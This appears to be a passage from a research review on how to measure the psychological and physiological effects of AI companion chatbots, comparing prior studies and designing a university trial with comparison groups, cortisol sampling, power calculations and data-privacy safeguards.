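The other experiment had many more participants and measured loneliness. In *Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human*, Loveys, Sagar and colleagues (2021) had 198 adults in New Zealand spend 15 minutes telling personal things to a digital human, an animated character on a screen. Some people saw an expressive face, some a neutral face and some a black screen. The voice was either emotional or neutral. The researchers recorded heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance during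 the conversation. Afterwards, participants rated their loneliness and stress, and how close, supported and cared for they felt.

Women felt less lonely and stressed when the character had a neutral face than when it had no face, and the reverse was true for men. Neither heart rate nor skin temperature differed significantly between the versions, so someone relying on those two markers would have concluded that the character's appearance made no difference.

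Skin conductance was higher in men who heard the emotional voice, but men felt closer to the character and better supported when the voice was neutral, so their extra arousal may have been discomfort. Women preferred the emotional voice, so a similar rise in a woman might have reflected a more pleasant feeling.

Loveys and colleagues tested many combinations of face, voice, gender and outcome, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Because every participant talked to a digital human, the experiment can't show whether doing so is better than spending 15 minutes on something else.

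### How often the measures agreed

Five of these studies compared groups on both self-ratings and bodily measures. Their results matched in some cases but not in others.

| Study | Self-rated result | Bodily result | Did they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proctor and colleagues | Loneliness fell more with a person than with a chatbot | Heart rate variability fell with both | No |
| Mayer and colleagues | Less stress with a supposed AI | Cortisol fell faster with a supposed AI | Yes, when the researchers combined the groups |
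| Fang, Huang and colleagues | Anxiety fell more with therapy than with tips | Heart rate fell more with therapy; skin temperature did not differ | Yes for heart rate |
| *Moods, Bots, and Bodies* | More stress with a chatbot than with a teacher | More total activation, but the same pattern over time | Partly |
| Loveys and colleagues | Loneliness and stress depended on the face and the user's gender | No difference in heart rate or skin temperature | No |

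Self-ratings and bodily measurements matched fully or partly in three studies, all for stress or anxiety, but didn't match in either study that measured loneliness. Five studies with different tasks and sensors can't establish a rule, but the pattern is unsurprising because no bodily marker measures loneliness directly.

Whether self-reports and bodily measurements match also depends on which marker the researchers chose. If Fang, Huang and colleagues had measured only skin temperature, their trial would have seemed to show students reporting a benefit that did not show up in the bodily measurements.

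None of these studies recorded brain activity or tested people who already relied on an AI companion. Participants used an unfamiliar system chosen by the researchers, and the longest studies lasted four weeks. Other recent work uses sensors for different purposes. *In Situ Analysis of Electrodermal Activity* (Lim, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recorded skin conductance while students learned from language models, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) used heart rate and pupil size in an experiment on how chatbots persuade people.

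Equipment problems, which occur even in short trials, are one obstacle to longer ones. *Investigating "Another Me" digital twin technology* tested software that imitates a particular person. The researchers planned to monitor heart rate continuously with a smartwatch, but technical problems forced them to take occasional pulse readings with an arm cuff instead. They acknowledge that they may have missed brief changes in pulse, the trial's main outcome.

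The lack of established users matters because familiarity may itself affect the body. In the experiment by Seltzer and colleagues, girls' cortisol fell after they heard their mothers on the phone, possibly because the voice was familiar. Someone who has confided in the same AI companion every night for a year might respond to it differently from a student using it for the first time in a laboratory.

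## What a sound mixed trial would require

A mixed design, which measures self-ratings and physiological markers in the same people, could help a university decide whether to offer first-year students an AI companion. Before buying any sensors, the researchers would have to decide what they are testing and what they will compare it with.

### Fixing the claim

The university could make several claims for the chatbot, and each needs different measures. To show that it eases loneliness, researchers need a loneliness questionnaire, repeated over weeks, and ideally a record of how often students see other people. To show that it calms acute stress, they need a stressful event and a stress rating soon afterwards, plus heart rate or cortisol if the university also claims a physical effect. To show that it improves health, they need months of follow-up and outcomes such as illness or resting blood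 pressure.

The researchers also have to define the chatbot. In *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026) call "we tested ChatGPT" too vague, because the underlying model, its instructions, its safety filters and the app around it all affect what users experience. If the company updates the model in week three, students finish the trial with a different companion than they started with. The researchers should fix the version for the whole trial or, if they can't, record every change.

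The trial described here tests two claims, one in the laboratory and one in the field. The first is that 15 minutes with the companion helps students recover from stress, both physically and in how they feel. The second is that six weeks of daily use makes them less lonely.

### Choosing the comparison groups

Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, describe a planned review of comparison groups in chatbot trials. They argue that many are badly matched, as when researchers compare a highly engaging chatbot with minimal educational material. A dull comparison can inflate the chatbot's measured benefit, and one that contains some of the same helpful ingredients can hide it.

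No single comparison solves both problems, so the university's trial has four, alongside the group that uses the companion.

| Comparison group | What the students do | What it means if the companion group does better |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | Chat for the same time in the same app about films, recipes or general knowledge | Emotional support adds something to chatting with a machine |
| Human texting partner | Text another student for the same time | The companion helps more than a peer does |
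| Journaling | Type about their day for the same time, with no reply | The replies help, beyond the writing |
| No contact | Only answer the questionnaires | The companion helps, or the hope and attention that come with it do |

The neutral chatbot is the most important comparison. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a critique of the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. They point out that comparison with a waiting list can't separate the effect of a personal, emotionally meaningful conversation from the effect of using a chatbot at all. They would have compared personal conversations with impersonal ones, instead of with conversations on any topic the user liked.

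People seem to keep conversations impersonal when asked. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a trial with the same design. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people assigned personal topics and a negligible share among those assigned impersonal ones. Among people who could talk about anything, it made up 9.6%. So if the university told students to chat freely with the companion, most of their conversations might not test emotional support.

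The neutral chatbot should still be pleasant to talk to, because a frustrating one, like the limited bot in De Freitas's experiment, could make any companion chatbot look helpful by comparison.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience* shows one way to keep the comparison credible. In this app trial, the researchers replaced the coaching with attention and memory exercises and personality questions for the control group. They wanted both groups to be equally keen to feel better, eager to please the researchers and confident in the app.

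The university can check whether it has succeeded by asking students, after their first session, how much they expect their activity to help. Birk and colleagues describe a study in which collections of popular online content seemed as credible as purpose-built programmes and raised similar expectations. In that study, the programmes' advantage in outcomes was below d = 0.15.

Students won't necessarily expect too much of the companion. In the week-long trial in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, participants underestimated how much the chatbot would reduce their loneliness.

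Matched comparison groups control for expectation better than a physiological marker does, because expectation can change the marker too. If students using the neutral chatbot have the same hopes as those using the companion chatbot, the effects of those hopes largely cancel out in the comparison. This also works for loneliness.

The human texting partner serves a different purpose, which is to tell the university whether pairing students up would work better than paying for a chatbot. Students' expectations will differ because they know whether they are texting a person. Researchers who study talking therapies often use friendly conversation as a placebo. *Breathing control training as a treatment for functional seizures (BREATHS trial)* calls this "befriending" and says it matches therapy for expectation and enjoyment without producing a specific benefit on most outcomes. Befriending can't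 be a placebo for an AI companion, because friendly conversation is the treatment being tested.

UBC's trial ran its chatbot, human texting and journaling groups on the same messaging platform, Discord, which removed one difference between them. But a one-sentence journal entry takes much less time than a conversation, so a sound trial would have the journaling group write for as long as the other groups chat.

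Students in the no-contact group should answer the same questionnaires as everyone else, because people can improve after only answering questions. The paper on De Freitas's week-long trial suggests, for example, that people who only rated their loneliness may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring.

In *Effects of a Chatbot-Based Intervention on Stress and Health-Related Parameters* (Schillings, Meißner and colleagues, 2024), 59 stressed adults were given a three-week chatbot programme while another 59 only answered questions. Wellbeing in the question-only group rose by about four points out of 100 between successive main assessments, and the chatbot group did not improve significantly faster. Some of that rise may have happened because the researchers recruited people at a stressful time. Without the question-only group, they could have credited the improvement to the chatbot.

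### An afternoon in the laboratory

The laboratory part uses the Trier stress test. Students first spend a week getting used to their assigned activity, because comfort from a stranger may work differently from comfort from a familiar companion. Guingrich and Graziano cite research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form.

Each student then comes in for one two-hour session.

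| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 pm | The student arrives, sits down and rests |
| 2:30 | First saliva sample and stress rating, then ten minutes to prepare |
| 2:40 | Speech and mental arithmetic |
| 2:50 | Stress rating, then 15 minutes of the assigned activity |
| 3:05 | Stress rating |
| 3:10, 3:20, 3:35 and 3:50 | Saliva samples |
| 3:50 | Final stress rating and an explanation of the test |

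The later saliva samples matter most because they show whether the test raised cortisol. *The Relationship Between Perceived Control and Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal Axis Reactivity* cites studies in which cortisol peaked 10 to 20 minutes after a stress test ended, so researchers should sample 30 to 45 minutes after the speech begins, which here means between 3:10 and 3:25.

But the support begins ten minutes after the speech does, and cortisol takes another 30 to 45 minutes to reflect it, so the effect should appear between 3:20 and 3:35. The 3:35 sample is therefore the best single measure of the companion's effect, and the 3:50 sample shows whether any difference lasts. Stopping at 3:10 would mostly measure the response to the speech, much as some dog studies sampled too early to detect the dog's effect.

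All sessions should be in the afternoon, with each group spread evenly across the available times, so that cortisol's daily decline affects the groups equally. *Reducing neuroendocrine psychosocial stress response*, a trial of online mental training, used a window from noon to 6 pm. Its rules for participants would also suit this trial: no alcohol for 24 hours beforehand, and no exercise, coffee, food, smoking or toothbrushing for two hours beforehand.

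Mayer and colleagues also recorded age, sex, body mass index, smoking, hormonal contraceptive use, shift work, hours awake and room temperature. The university should decide which of these to adjust for before it sees any results, because adjusting can change the conclusion, as it did for Mayer's avatar group.

Typing needs its own control because it may raise heart rate. Everyone should sit at the same kind of desk, and the no-contact group could spend 15 minutes typing out a dull text. Typing would then be a less likely explanation for any difference in heart rate between the groups.

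Some students will have little physical reaction to the Trier test. *Randomized controlled evaluation of the psychophysiological effects of social support stress management* says that the test produces strong hormonal and cardiovascular responses in 70 to 80% of people. If the companion helped only the students who responded to the test, an effect of d = 0.4 among them would shrink to about 0.3 in the whole group.

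The analysis would need to include students who show little or no cortisol response. Cortisol peaks after the support has begun, so a good companion might keep some students' cortisol low enough that they look like non-responders, and excluding them would remove some of the companion's successes.

Each student should take the stress test only once, since people get used to it. *Resilience as a predictor of habituation* used repeated tests, so the researchers had to guard against participants memorising the speech or sums or getting used to the judges.

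Researchers could also give the same test after weeks of companion use, to see whether users had become less reactive to stress. The social support study tested women for this an average of 24 days after their training had ended. Reduced reactivity would be a separate claim about the companion and would need its own trial.

### Six weeks of ordinary use

The field part uses different students. They do their assigned activity for ten minutes a day for six weeks, then lose access, and answer a final set of questionnaires four weeks later.

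Guingrich and Graziano show that people will keep to such a routine. Their participants earned bonuses for doing the task on at least five days a week, and both groups averaged 6.6 days. Four weeks after the study, 133 of the 155 people who finished it answered a follow-up survey.

Daily ratings should be short. Schillings and colleagues asked for ratings twice a day, and the chatbot group completed 48% of them and the comparison group 66%. If tired chatbot users skipped the ratings on their worst days, the remaining ratings would overstate the chatbot's benefit.

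Participants would find it easier to keep answering two questions each evening, on loneliness and stress. The questions should come at a fixed time rather than straight after a chat. Shimgekar and colleagues gave their monthly stress questionnaire just after conversations, and they acknowledge that this may have lowered the scores in both groups. The full loneliness scale is needed only at the start, end and follow-up.

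If the trial includes a wearable, every group should have one, including the students with no contact. Otherwise, as in Shimgekar's study, the researchers will have no heart rates to compare with. Neither the students nor the companion should see the readings during the trial, because a warning about stress could change how a student feels.

Night-time readings are easier to interpret than daytime ones, since sleeping students aren't typing or climbing stairs. They can't show whether a particular chat was calming, but they are suited to measuring the effect of six weeks of use.

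Researchers should also ask students weekly whether they have used other chatbots. Shoesmith and colleagues recommend something similar in dog trials, where participants may have a dog at home.

To learn whether heavy use is harmful, the university would have to randomly assign some students to use the companion for longer, as Ophir and colleagues recommend.

They also recommend analysing the change in loneliness instead of the final score. This alone would not solve the problem, because a model that already adjusts for the starting score gives the same estimate for time spent chatting either way.

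Researchers should also plan for the end of students' access to the companion. Shoesmith and colleagues ask dog researchers to say how they will support participants when contact with the animal ends. Some students will have confided in the companion every night for six weeks. They should know the end date from the start, and researchers should check on them in the first week without the companion and again a month later.

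### How many students

Birk and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 39 trials of AI chatbots for depression and anxiety, with average benefits of 0.28 to 0.31 standard deviations, so d = 0.3 is a reasonable effect to plan for. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the trial needs about 175 people per group (15.7 / 0.3²).

Measuring the outcome before the trial as well can reduce that number. If the starting and final scores correlate at r, the starting scores account for r² of the variation in the final ones. Adjusting for them removes that share, so the required number falls to 175 × (1 − r²).

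In Mayer's experiment, about 80% of the variation in cortisol was between people and only 20% was between samples from the same person. This implies a correlation of about 0.8 between two samples from one session, which would reduce the requirement from 175 participants per group to 63 (175 × 0.36). Measurements taken weeks apart are usually less correlated. Assuming a correlation of 0.4, the trial would need 147 per group (175 × 0.84).

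| Correlation with the starting measurement | Students needed per group | To recruit per group if 15% drop out | To recruit for all five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 175 | 206 | 1,030 |
| 0.4 | 147 | 173 | 865 |
| 0.8 | 63 | 75 | 375 |

The figure of 63 is probably too low. Mayer's participants did not take the Trier test, and people's reactions to it vary so much that a sample taken beforehand will predict later samples less well than in Mayer's study. If the correlation between the earlier and later samples were 0.6, the trial would need 112 students per group.

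Loneliness scores may be steadier than cortisol. Ophir and colleagues note that starting loneliness strongly predicted loneliness four weeks later in the ChatGPT trial (coefficient 0.877). If the correlation was about that high, around 40 students per group would be enough to detect d = 0.3 on the questionnaire.

The effect may also be smaller than 0.3. A companion's advantage over a well-matched neutral chatbot could easily be 0.15, which would take about 700 people per group to detect, or 250 with a correlation of 0.8. The effect on cortisol could be smaller still, because cortisol follows felt stress only loosely. A university that can't recruit that many students can still run the trial, but it should say in advance how large an effect it could detect. Shimgekar and colleagues reported that their groups of 30 gave adequate power only for effects of about d = 0.74 or larger.

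### Deciding in advance what the results will mean

Publishing hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data makes it harder for researchers to pick out a flattering result later. Guingrich and Graziano registered seven hypotheses, including one that Replika would be no more habit-forming than word games. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* states in its abstract that the UBC trial's hypotheses were also registered.

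Each part of the university's trial needs one primary outcome. In the field part, it is the loneliness score at six weeks. In the laboratory part, it is cortisol at 3:35, because the claim tested there includes an effect on the body. The main comparison in both parts is between the companion and the neutral chatbot.

A mixed trial also has to say how the researchers will interpret disagreements between the measures. For the laboratory part, the university could commit itself to these rules:

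- If the stress test doesn't raise cortisol in the no-contact group, the cortisol results count neither for nor against the companion.
- If stress ratings improve more with the companion than with the neutral chatbot but cortisol doesn't, the university may say that students feel calmer. It may not say that their bodies recover faster, and it may not dismiss the ratings as politeness.
- If cortisol improves but the ratings don't, the university may claim faster physical recovery but may not promise students that they will feel better.
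- If both improve compared with no contact but not compared with the neutral chatbot, the university gives no credit to emotional support.

The trial should also define what counts as finding no effect. With 63 students per group and a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error is about ±0.21 standard deviations. A measured difference of zero would therefore rule out a benefit of 0.3. If the measured difference is 0.15, the true one could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.36, and the researchers should call the result inconclusive.

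### Checks that don't involve the body

To test a claim about loneliness, recording what students do may be more useful than recording their heart rate. Time with other people is the most obvious thing to record, since Zhang and colleagues found that intense chatbot users had less of it. Students could list each evening whom they had met or called, and those willing could share the number of their calls and messages, but not the content.

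A trial that measures people's contact with others should still ask about loneliness, because the two are only loosely related. A change in contact can also show a harm or benefit that the loneliness score doesn't capture.

Another useful measure is whether participants keep up the activity after the trial ends. In the UBC trial, students who texted a peer became less lonely and tended to continue afterward. But chatbot users were also more likely to continue than journal writers, although they were no less lonely. Continuing therefore seems to reflect enjoyment or convenience as well as benefit.

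It is not a good measure of dependence by itself either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up found word games more habit-forming than Replika, but few people would call word-game players emotionally dependent. A better measure would combine app records with questions about cancelled plans, failed attempts to cut down and distress when the companion is unavailable. A small behavioural test, such as the optional goodbye in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, could also detect attachment.

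Averages can hide the students most at risk. Birk and colleagues cite phone data from more than 6,000 young Americans whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, while a small subset spent more than 40 minutes. The university should therefore report the heaviest users' results separately.

In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika users agreed more strongly than word-game players with statements such as "I want or need company right now" after one and two weeks, though the difference had gone by day 21. Chatting might have encouraged them to seek out friends, or left them wanting company they didn't have. A record of whom they met that week could have helped show which had happened.

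Friends can report what students may not notice or admit. Each student could name a friend or roommate before random assignment, and researchers could ask that person how often the student went out or cancelled plans. Questions about visible behaviour are more reliable than questions about loneliness, which a friend can only guess at. The friend may well find out that the student is using the chatbot, so this check is only partly blinded.

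Sleep matters for health whatever its effect on mood, and the wearable can estimate it. But these devices infer sleep from movement and pulse, so they can record lying still as sleep. The rings in Shimgekar's study recorded some runs as swimming. A short sleep diary would help catch the worst errors.

Visits to the counselling service are easy to count but hard to interpret. A student may stop going because the companion has helped, or because it has become a poor replacement for a counsellor. Also, few students will visit during any six-week period.

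The trial should record harm as carefully as benefit. Birk and colleagues want researchers to define harmful events in advance, say how they will monitor for them and set a threshold for stepping in. For a companion chatbot, such events would include worsening symptoms, a bad reply to someone in crisis and compulsive use.

### Cost and missing data

The stress test would require the most resources. One room can hold three two-hour sessions between noon and 6 pm, so testing 375 students would take 125 afternoons, with two judges at each session. The students would also provide 1,875 saliva samples. Without the adjustment for starting cortisol, the trial would need 1,030 students and 344 afternoons.

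The field part costs less per person but involves more people. Guingrich and Graziano paid each participant $110, plus bonuses, for three weeks. At that rate, paying 865 students would cost about $95,000 for three weeks and roughly twice as much for six, not including the rings. The university could run the trial in waves and reuse the rings, as long as each wave included all five groups.

Some wearable data will be missing. Shimgekar and colleagues had heart rate readings during only 28% of the ring group's sessions. Their ring could record every second if the wearer started a special session, but doing so makes the chat feel more like an experiment.

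The university should decide beforehand how many nights of data a week needs to be usable, and report how often each group wore the ring. Students may take it off when they are ill, drunk or staying with someone, so the missing nights probably differ from the recorded ones. If one group wears the ring less, a difference in average heart rate could come from the missing nights.

### Who should hold the bodily data

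A companion company already has some of its users' most private conversations. Heart rate data would let it see which messages had excited or upset them, even when they hadn't said so. It could use that knowledge to comfort people, but also to keep them chatting or to sell them a subscription at a vulnerable moment.

Shimgekar and colleagues point out that mental health apps have shared users' data with third parties without disclosing it. In their own study, they stored names and account details separately from the research data, kept the data on university systems, and used a language model service that excluded participants' data from training. But they received the ring's readings through its manufacturer, so a second company also had those readings.

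In the university's trial, the companion company should receive no bodily data. The researchers could collect chat records and ring data separately, under code numbers, and combine them on their own systems. They should turn off any measurement they don't plan to use. Shimgekar's ring recorded temperature, for example, but the chatbot never mentioned it. Students should be able to see and delete their data, and the laboratory should destroy saliva samples after testing because they contain DNA.

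The trial would also need to handle chat records carefully. Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end of their study to ask for permission to collect conversations, because people may write differently if they know someone will read their messages. They also told participants not to disclose sensitive information to Replika. That was sensible, but a trial of emotional support has to let students discuss sensitive matters and protect what they write.

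### When to leave the marker out

The field part could omit the ring. Its claim is about loneliness, which night-time heart rate doesn't measure, and the money saved might pay for a larger neutral chatbot group or a longer follow-up. The university should include the ring only if it also wants to make a claim about sleep or the body.

Researchers should also leave a marker out if they can't say beforehand which result would count against the companion, if they can't recruit enough people to detect a plausible effect, or if a small pilot shows that students confide less while wearing sensors. Uninformative readings could do harm, since a company could advertise one that was favourable by chance, and a sceptic could use an unfavourable one to dismiss students who really did feel better.
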